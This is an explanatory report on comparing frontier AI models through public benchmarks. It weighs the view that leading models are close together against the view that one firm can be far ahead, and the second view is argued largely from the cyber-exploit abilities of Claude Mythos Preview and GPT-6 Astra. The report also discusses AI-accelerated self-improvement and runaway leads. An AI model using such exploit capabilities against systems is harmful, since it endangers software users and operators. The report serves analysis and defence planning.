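# How much frontier AI models differ in capability, judged by public benchmarks

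## What is being compared, and what counts as a large difference

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The frontier models of December 2026 write software, reason about physics and mathematics, operate a computer, and work for hours or days on a user's task. Several companies make them, and they usually publish a table of test scores with each new release. The leading scores are often close together. Some people take this to mean that the models are about equally capable, while others think one company can hold a large lead that the scores barely reflect. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly because they use "far ahead" in different senses.

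### The companies and their models

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the models at the top of the public rankings. Anthropic makes the Claude models, of which Fable is the most capable on general sale and Opus, Sonnet and Haiku are cheaper. OpenAI makes the GPT models. Its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the company's frontier model and Sol as its efficient model for everyday work. Google makes the Gemini models, and the versions of Gemini 4 are named after chemical elements, such as Carbon, Argon and Neon. In mid-November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Both were ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 60 points, and Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 59.

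Other American developers are xAI (Grok), Meta (Muse) and Amazon (Ergo). The main Chinese ones are Alibaba (Qwen), DeepSeek, Moonshot (Kimi) and Zhipu (GLM). Many of the Chinese models, and Amazon's Ergo, are open-weight. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines this as releasing the trained weights, the numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download and run. Customers can reach Claude only through servers that Anthropic or its partners control. The difference matters for safety because a developer can filter requests or shut a model off on its own servers, but not on somebody else's machine.

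Claude Mythos appears beside Claude Fable in many score tables. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the two are "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. When they flag a request, the system usually passes it to an older, weaker Claude model (Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology). Mythos has fewer of these restrictions, and Anthropic gives it only to organisations that apply and pass vetting. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the first pair under these names also had the same capabilities, and Mythos 5 went out only in a limited release.

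A Claude score can belong to a model that most customers cannot use. On the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic reports nearly the same score for Fable (74.6%) and Mythos (75.3%) on a test of scientific research. In the cybersecurity rows of the same table, Mythos is the only model of the newest generation with any figures.

### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. A tester runs the model in a harness, which is the software, tools and instructions around it, and chooses an effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. The model attempts each task, often several times, and a grader marks the results.

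Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer. Artificial Analysis runs every task three times, and automatic tests decide whether each attempt passes, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its account of its methods. The score is the share of attempts that pass. Other benchmarks need more judgement to grade. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions with open answers, and a second language model checks each answer against the correct one. In FrontierCode 2.0, a model writes changes to real software projects. Automatic tests and a language-model judge grade the changes, and failing any essential check reduces the score for that task to zero. AutomationBench gives no credit for a completed task if the model broke a rule along the way, so a capable but careless model can do badly on it.

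All these choices affect the result. On FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic lists 49.1% for Fable 5.2 at a very high effort setting and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon at a medium one. The eight-point gap is therefore between two models at different settings, but a reader who skips the small print will attribute it to the models alone.

Scores come from three types of publisher. Developers publish them at release and choose which tests and rival models to include. Independent testers, such as Artificial Analysis and the research group Epoch AI, run models themselves and collect results from elsewhere. Government institutes also test models, and the UK AI Security Institute has tested some before their release. Developers' own figures deserve the most caution. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, notes cases in which models did worse in outside tests than their developers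 had reported. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick flattering results, so it adds its own evaluations and results from independent leaderboards, which are published whether or not they favor the developer.

No single benchmark covers everything a frontier model does, and Epoch AI estimates that most are useful for only one to three years before the best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. Testers therefore build composite indices, which combine a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis computes its Intelligence Index from nine benchmarks and gives knowledge work, coding, science and general questions a quarter of the weight each. FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the total, so a model that gains ten points on it gains 1.5 points on the index. Artificial Analysis chose these weights, and a company that buys AI only to write software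 has no reason to use the same ones.

Epoch AI's composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), instead estimates how hard each benchmark is statistically, from the results. It too measures broad ability, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is very good in its own field.

Every score also carries some luck, and a confidence interval expresses how much. It is a range around the measured score, calculated so that, if testers repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh tasks of the same kind, a stated share of the ranges (usually 95%) would contain the model's true success rate. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks, the 95% interval is roughly

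*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

If a model passes 40 of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, or 61%, the formula gives a range from about 49% to 72%. Running each task three times reduces the uncertainty from chance variation between attempts, but not the uncertainty from which 66 tasks the benchmark contains. On a test of 3,000 questions, the size of Artificial Analysis' test of factual knowledge, the margin for the same success rate would be less than two points either way. When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task can reduce the uncertainty somewhat. Even so, a lead of four or five points on a short benchmark is weak evidence that one model is better.

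Composite indices also have intervals. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each ECI score a 90% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval. Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, the true value has a 90% chance of lying inside this interval.

### Four meanings of "far ahead"

The simplest measure of the difference between two models is the gap between their scores on a test, but the same gap can mean different things at different points on the scale. A model that goes from 50% to 55% has eliminated a tenth of its failures, while one that goes from 90% to 95% has eliminated half. Points on different indexes aren't equivalent either, so "three points ahead" means little unless the reader knows what the scale is and how fast scores on it have been rising.

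"Far ahead" can also refer to rank. Rank is easy to report, but it omits the size of the gaps between models and depends heavily on what the tester chose to measure. The following scores come from the table Anthropic published with Fable 5.2.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 (coding) | 49.1% | 45.5% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research) | 74.6% | 58.7% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
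| AutomationBench (business tasks) | 51.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (knowledge work, Elo rating) | 1785 | 1800 | 1569 | 1611 |

Fable leads on coding and research, Gemini on business tasks, and Opus, Anthropic's cheaper model, on knowledge work. Opus has a tiny lead of 15 Elo points on AA-Briefcase, which rates models using pairwise comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means Opus would win about 52 of every 100 comparisons.

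Independent testers disagree about first place too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 professional tasks, the same month Artificial Analysis placed it second. The paper also called the model bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported that the model led the overall ECI and set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 by three points in software.

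A third way to state a lead is in time. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took an open-weight model's score and counted the days since a publicly available proprietary model first matched it. When the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, Claude Fable 5.1 had already been at that level for 64 days. By December 3 the gap was 93 days, although Kimi had not changed. Months are easier to grasp than index points, but one has to say whether the gap is counted up to the open-weight model's release or up to the present.

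Finally, a model may be able to do something that no rival can. This is probably what most people picture when they hear that a company is far ahead. Average scores show it poorly because one such ability may affect only a small part of an index. A top score also does not prove that a model has such an ability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that led Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees.

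A hypothetical example shows how widely these meanings can differ. An index averages ten tests with equal weight. Model A averages 70 on nine of them and scores 0 on the tenth, a set of very long jobs. Model B averages 65 on the nine and scores 35 on the tenth, where every other model scores 0. Overall, A scores 63 on the index and B scores 62.

The difference between A and B can be correctly described in four ways. In points, they are almost level. In rank, A is first and B is fourth, because two other models scored 62.6 and 62.3. In time, B is eight months behind, supposing that progress on this index has been slow and the first model to reach 62 came out eight months ago. But B is the only model that can finish any of the long jobs, so a customer who needs them done would call B far ahead and A useless.

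Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared open-weight with closed models as of September 1. The best open model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, ranked fifth behind four closed models, and was about four months behind in time. Closed models could also handle tasks of eight to twelve hours, which open models could not yet do. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, concluded that open models had caught up. Someone who cared mainly about the longest tasks could have used the same figures to argue that they had not.

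### Why the size of the gap matters

Forecasts about the AI industry depend on how far apart the leading models are. If AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, a company with a real lead might widen it until nobody can catch up. This is more plausible if the front-runner is a year ahead than if rivals match each release within weeks.

The gap also affects whether holding a model back does any good. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first considered its Mythos model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were sufficient, and let only a handful of organisations use it. Less than three months later, it released a public version with safeguards. Such a restriction protects people only while no other company offers the same abilities with weaker safeguards.

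Governments face a similar problem when they act against a particular model. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that, by Anthropic's account, barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Louie, *TAI #209*). Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and later restored access. An order like this withholds something important only if no other company sells an equally capable model; otherwise, its main effect is to move customers to competitors.

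People who defend computer systems have the most practical interest in the answer. Once an open-weight model matches the cyber abilities of today's best closed models, attackers can run it without the developer's filters, so the lag between closed and open models is roughly the time defenders have to find and fix weaknesses first. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in October that the best open-weight model scored about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models had six to seven months earlier. How much warning this gives defenders depends on whether such scores track what attackers can do.

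Readers of these scores fall into roughly three groups. Some think the leading models score alike because they are nearly equal in capability, and that no company is far ahead. Others think averages hide real leads, especially in the ability to attack computer systems. A third group doubts that public scores can settle the question, because the tests are imprecise and companies may have stronger models than the ones they release.

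## The view that the leading models are close together

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks argued in a post on X that the most alarming forecasts about AI had failed. Sacks, a technology investor, was then the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He disputed the idea of a rapid takeoff, in which one company's AI improves itself so quickly that rivals cannot catch up.

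### Sacks's argument

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reprints the post. Sacks observed that the leading models were "clustering around similar performance benchmarks" and that companies kept leapfrogging each other with new versions, which he thought "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He added that models were developing separate strengths, in coding, mathematics or personality, whereas in the takeoff story one model would become best at everything.

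The second observation, that the lead kept changing in 2025, is stronger evidence than close scores on a given day, which can be a coincidence. If having the best model made a company much faster at building the next one, the company in front should have stayed there.

Sacks welcomed this. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" because many companies had converged on similar capabilities. Sacks's worst case was a single dominant AI company working closely with the state, and he thought strong competitors made that harder. He also expected a large role for open-weight models, which he estimated gave 80–90% of the capability at 10–20% of the cost.

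Sacks counted five major American companies at the frontier but didn't name them, and Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, listed eight plausible candidates. Sacks hedged his main claim, saying "The AI race is highly dynamic so this could change." He added that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* raised the possibility that a company that did not yet exist could overtake all of them, as Google once did in web search.

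The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, endorsed Sacks's post in the title he gave it. Cowen was "quite pleased" with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme utopian and destructive scenarios, and he found the replies to Sacks on X unconvincing. His view concerns how fast the whole field is moving as well as who is in front, and the leading models can be close together whether progress is fast or slow.

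People with quite different politics also think the models are close. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) describes the models as "basically commodities", with open-weight and Chinese competitors only a few months behind. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), argued in June that a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before rivals catch up and profit margins fall. If that is right, developers already plan their finances around short leads, but a new model is also worth a premium while it is new.

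In 2025 Sacks found the closeness of rivals reassuring, but by 2026 he saw the closeness of a Chinese rival as a source of pressure. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, he treated its performance as a reason for the United States not to slow down. Anthropic had recently proposed letting the government block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and Sacks wanted "targeted" measures instead. In August, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026), he dismissed as "hubristic" the reported idea that Anthropic might end up as the only private company.

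### What the Arena ratings show

The most cited numbers for this view come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which concludes that the gap between top models is shrinking and that capability is "no longer a clear differentiator". The report relies mainly on Arena, a website where the public compares models.

A visitor to Arena types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models they were. Arena uses a statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, to give each AI model a rating, choosing the ratings that make the recorded votes as probable as possible. Visitors tend to prefer long and neatly formatted answers, so Arena also offers ratings adjusted for style, which Stanford HAI used.

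Arena reports the ratings on the scale that chess players use. If model A has rating *R*ᴬ and model B has rating *R*ᴮ, the expected share of votes for A, with ties counted as half a vote each, is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400)).

The formula can also convert a win rate into a rating gap. If A wins 60 of every 100 votes against B, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. If B beats C by the same margin, A's rating is about 141 points above C's, and the formula predicts that A would win 69% of votes between them, even if no visitor has compared the two.

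The ratings for March 2026, taking each company's best model, were as follows. The last column comes from the formula.

| Company | Arena rating | Points behind Anthropic | Expected share of votes for Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | – | – |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 | 51% |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 | 51% |
| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 | 53% |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 | 58% |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 | 61% |

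Visitors were therefore almost equally likely to prefer the first company's model or the fourth's. Even against DeepSeek's model, which was 79 points behind, Anthropic's would lose about two votes in five. By this measure, the leading companies have moved much closer together. A year earlier, the top four spanned about 97 points, enough for the first to win 64% of votes against the fourth. In early 2023, OpenAI led Google by 205 points, which corresponds to winning 76% of votes.

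Stanford HAI found a similar pattern between countries. The best American model led the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points on Arena, and the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025. The gap between closed and open-weight models fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, but then widened to 49.

The report also gives these gaps as percentages, which are misleading because the zero point of an Elo-style scale is arbitrary. A 39-point lead becomes 2.7% when divided by the Chinese model's rating of 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted votes would not change, but the same lead would become 1.6%. The meaningful figure is the leading model's expected share of votes, which is about 56% here.

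A vote share near 50% can also hide a large difference on hard requests. Suppose two models answer 90% of requests equally well, so visitors split evenly on those, and the better model wins four times out of five on the remaining 10%. It would win 45% + 8% = 53% of all votes, which corresponds to the 22-point rating gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Two models that differ slightly on every request could produce the same gap, so Arena's overall rating can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

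Companies may also tune their models to Arena. Singh and colleagues, cited by Stanford HAI, argued in 2025 that developers who can privately test several variants of a model can select the one that visitors like best. They also showed that training on more Arena-style data improves results on tests derived from Arena. That year critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards, which Meta disputed. If every large company tunes its models to visitors' tastes, the models' ratings will converge somewhat faster than their abilities.

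The leading models also score close together on tests that have definite tasks and, unlike Arena, don't depend on what visitors like to read. Stanford HAI found as little as three percentage points between the top 15 models in tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning.

### Why competitors end up with similar models

People who think the models are close usually explain it by the companies' shared methods, staff, and chips, and their access to each other's results. Each explanation has some support, but little of it is quantitative.

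Published methods are the easiest explanation for the convergence to document. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model and described how it had trained the model to reason. The method, called GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to the same question, scores them by fixed rules, and reinforces the ones that do better than the rest of the group. This made training simpler by removing the need for a second "critic" model. Any laboratory could try the published method. But the most capable models are now among the least transparent, as Stanford HAI also notes, so publication probably explains less of the convergence today than it did a few years ago.

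Employees who move between companies can take unpublished knowledge with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Meta hired Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI in 2025 to be chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. Such researchers know which expensive experiments failed, so their new employers can skip them. This may help explain why American companies' models stay close to each other in capability, though it does less to explain why Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models are close to them.

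OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's chips, Google on its own, and Anthropic on a mixture that includes Amazon's, so similar chips are a weaker explanation for the convergence than they may seem. The American companies have all been able to buy enormous amounts of computing power of roughly comparable quality. US export controls restricted Chinese companies' access to the best chips, but they still finished within 40 points on Arena. Stanford HAI calls the convergence between the two countries "particularly notable" because it came out of two distinct development environments.

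The remaining explanation is copying. In distillation, a developer trains its model on large numbers of answers from somebody else's. Simon Willison's Weblog reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations". Amodei has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, but his complaint makes sense only if it helps followers catch up. However, a follower can distil only a model it has access to, and imitation alone will rarely produce a better model than the original. Distillation could therefore explain a short lag behind the leader, but it is a poor explanation of leapfrogging, which requires a company to discover something its rivals have not.

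Some of these causes would last longer than others. If the leader stopped releasing its best models, a follower that depends on distillation would fall behind, but one with its own researchers and chips would not.

### Whether clustering rules out a runaway leader

The people Sacks was criticising can reply that they had predicted a leader would pull away once AI could do much of the work of AI research, which it could not do in August 2025. On this reading, everyone, including those who thought a takeoff was coming, should have expected the leading models to be close together before it began. The clustering in 2025 is evidence against any prediction that a leader would have pulled away by then, but it is much weaker evidence about 2027.

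Sacks's side can answer that a forecast that fits every observation is not very useful. If both clustering and a widening gap are compatible with a takeoff, it is hard to see what would count as evidence against one. This objection is fair, and a simple model helps to answer it.

Suppose company B is two months behind company A, and each company's rate of progress depends only on how good its own best model is. B will then reach every level two months after A did, even if progress speeds up. A's lead in points on a benchmark index is whatever it gains in two months. If both companies gain 12 points a year, A leads by 2 points. If self-improvement raises their pace to 48 points a year, A leads by 8, though B is still only two months behind. Scores that are close before an acceleration may therefore spread apart during it. To lengthen its lead in time, A needs some advantage besides self-improvement,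 such as earning enough from its lead to buy more chips than B, or withholding its best model so that B can no longer distill it.

B also never overtakes A in this model. Sacks did observe leapfrogging, so having the best model can't have been the main thing that determined who built the next one in 2025. Those who expect a takeoff can agree with that and add that the models of 2025 were poor researchers. The two sides disagree about whether the leapfrogging will continue as the models get better at research.

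There are signs that this condition is now partly met. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and that this was starting across the industry. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026) quotes the passage, but argues that readers should disregard what AI companies say about risk because the same companies keep accelerating. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement which 1,386 employees of AI companies signed in July, is more guarded. It says the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". The best outside evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year, largely because AI sped up internal development. *Will Democrats splinter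 on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported the estimate in November.

The close scores in March may have hidden a real lead. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes a near-consensus among insiders in late 2025 and early 2026 that Anthropic had pulled ahead where it mattered, above all in coding agents. In July Elon Musk, whose company xAI had been second on Arena in March, conceded that nobody had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, saying "I was clearly wrong" (Zimmermann 2026, *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner*). As a competitor, he had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. The 8-point spread in March evidently did not guarantee parity four months later.

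By November the gap at the top had closed again. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI and trailed it by three points on Artificial Analysis' index. This is roughly what Sacks would have predicted, since a rival caught up even with AI speeding up research. But Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives both companies a model score of 174 and calls the frontier "a two-horse race". That is much narrower than vigorous competition among five American companies, and it is weak support for the balance of power among many factions that Srinivasan described.

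If self-improvement is starting across the industry, as Amodei remarked, one of the two claims that Cowen endorsed could be true without the other. Several companies could accelerate at about the same time, and their scores could stay close while all of them improved very fast. Sacks would then be right that no company is pulling away from the rest, but the extreme scenarios that Cowen doubted would still be possible. A tie between two companies on an index doesn't show how fast both are improving. The next several releases should give better evidence of whether having a lead helps a company extend it, depending on whether first place keeps changing and whether the companies that have fallen behind since March can catch up.

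## The view that one company can be far ahead

Two models can tie on an index even when one has a large lead in a skill the index barely measures. People who think one company can be far ahead make this argument mainly about the ability to break into computer systems. Their best case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026 and decided not to sell to the public.

### The announcement of Mythos Preview

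Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the model as "a leap in these cyber skills". According to the announcement, in a few weeks of testing it found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

Anthropic gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. The programme, Project Glasswing, began with eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft and Google, which makes competing models. More than 40 other organisations also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to hold the model back.

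Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the announcement, reports the model's general scores. The table lists five of them, with the largest lead over another company first.

| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lead over best rival, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software projects) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% | 54.2% | 20.1 |
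| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 56.8% | 40.0% | 39.8% | 44.4% | 12.4 |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 79.6% | 72.7% | 75.0% | – | 4.6 |
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% | 74.4% | 2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 94.3% | 0.2 |

R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) gives a median lead of 13.1 points for the comparisons in which Mythos Preview was ahead. The most impressive result is on SWE-bench Pro, where Mythos Preview failed 22.2% of the tasks and GPT-5.4, the best rival, failed 42.3%, so Mythos Preview had just over half as many failures. Anthropic checked whether the model had memorised solutions to SWE-bench problems. When it removed the suspect problems, the margin over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

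The mathematics benchmark, USAMO 2026, is the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems held after Mythos Preview's training data ended. Mythos Preview scored 55 points more than Opus 4.6, a model two months older. But GPT-5.4 had already reached 95.2%, so on this test Anthropic had mostly caught up with OpenAI.

Anthropic also tracked its models on its own version of the ECI, which includes benchmarks that it does not publish. It split the period before the announcement into an earlier and a later part and compared how fast its best score rose in each. The score rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast in the later part, depending on where Anthropic made the split. Mythos Preview's own score was also very uncertain, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure it precisely.

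### The cybersecurity figures

Anthropic gave its models flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed in a newer version and asked them to develop exploits, which are working means of using a flaw to attack. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) called Mythos Preview "in a different league". The system card describes a version of this test with 250 attempts. If the 181 successes came from that version, the success rate was about 72%.

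The test was easier than attacking a real browser because it left out several of Firefox's normal protections. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, so Anthropic repeated the test without those two flaws. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, the improvement was much smaller, from 67% for Opus 4.6 to 83% for Mythos. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, cites these scores to argue that the ability was not new. He notes that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 unknown flaws. He is right about finding flaws, but the large jump was in exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, confirmed in May that the ability to exploit flaws was one of Anthropic's main reasons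 for restricting the model.

A bigger weakness is that nearly all of these figures compare Mythos Preview with older Claude models. They show that Anthropic had improved a great deal, but the Olympiad scores show that a company can improve hugely and still be barely ahead of its rivals. One result in the system card does bear on other companies' models. Mythos Preview was the first frontier model to complete an outside tester's simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. Two weeks later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which came within about a point of Mythos Preview on CyberGym but trailed it by 19 points on SWE-bench Pro (Buntz, 2026, *How OpenAI's recently released GPT-5.5 stacks up with Anthropic's gated Claude Mythos*).

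### OpenAI's Critical threshold

In September OpenAI made a comparable claim about GPT-6 Astra, based on a threshold it had written down in advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model at the High level makes existing kinds of severe harm considerably more likely, while one at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm, "with no ready precedent". OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

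In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws and develop working exploits of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new strategy of attack against well-protected targets from start to finish.

A model rated High needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them even during development. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified what safeguards would be adequate. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from that year, said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity "sounds extremely high".

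OpenAI rated its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On August 7, it said it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra's cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By September 1, it had decided that Astra met that threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). The evidence included benchmark scores and expert assessments in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and developed working exploits for them. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development to strengthen its safeguards. It began a broad release on September 3 but limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

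The threshold leaves room for judgement, because the framework does not specify how many systems are "many" or how well protected they must be. It is also an absolute level, so reaching it is not direct evidence of a lead over rivals. Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model. Anthropic does not rate its models on OpenAI's scale, but its April description of Mythos Preview sounds much like the first condition. If Mythos Preview would have qualified, OpenAI reached this level about five months after Anthropic did.

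### Why averages can understate a lead

Astra also shows how an average can hide a change in one field. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra at 61.2 on Artificial Analysis' index, GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. On a new test of developing exploits for recently disclosed flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. A reader who looked only at the index would conclude that OpenAI had made almost no progress and was still well behind Anthropic.

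Even if cyber tests made up 5% of an index, the 33.5-point gap between Astra and Sol would add less than two points to the difference between their overall scores. Artificial Analysis' index has no separate cybersecurity category, so cyber skills affect a model's score only to the extent that they also help with coding or other work.

A single overall score also hides smaller differences. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude models were consistently better at software, and worse at mathematics, than their overall ECI scores suggest.

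Sacks could accept all of this, because he argued in 2025 that models were developing separate strengths, and a lead in cybersecurity could be one of them. His critics think cybersecurity differs from other specialties because a company that leads in it can do, or let others do, things that nobody else can prevent. They care about whether a model has crossed a threshold of usefulness, and a small lead may be enough to cross it.

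A benchmark of single steps can understate how much two models differ on a long task. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a model must get all of them right. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will finish the job in about 11% of attempts (0.8¹⁰). One that succeeds 95% of the time will finish it in about 60% (0.95¹⁰). The models would be 15 points apart on the benchmark, but only the second would finish the whole job more often than not.

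Anthropic's experience suggests that Mythos Preview had crossed a threshold of this kind, letting ordinary engineers do work that used to require a rare expert. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. The thousand runs that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

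But thresholds are less sharp if a model can try again. In the example, the weaker model would need about nine attempts on average to finish the job, and the stronger one fewer than two. For someone who can afford nine attempts and loses nothing from the failures, the gap is mainly a difference in cost. Attackers who must avoid detection can't always retry as freely.

### What a few months are worth

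A lead of a few months also means a larger gap in capability when progress is fast. The UK AI Security Institute measures models' cyber ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a human expert. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. If a company is *L* months ahead and the doubling time is *T*, its model can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*T*) times as long as its rival's. With a four-month lead, the tasks would be 1.4 times as long at the old rate and 1.8 times as long at the new one.

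Progress in general ability has sped up too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months. But this claim is about one model from one company, and Anthropic did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

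Project Glasswing was an attempt to make use of a short lead. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", so the partners had to find and fix as many flaws as possible before then. There is some evidence that defenders used the time. Luke Emberson, a researcher at Epoch AI, found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, according to the July 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*. That was more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. The timing fits, but the count doesn't show how many of these flaws were found by Mythos Preview rather than by other models or people.

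### The marketing objection

Companies gain from announcing that their product is dangerously good, which is the most common reason for doubting such claims. OpenAI made a similar claim in February 2019 about GPT-2, a model that could write passable paragraphs of text. In *Better language models and their implications*, the company said it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications". It released the full model that November. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never materialised, probably in part because similar models had already become available.

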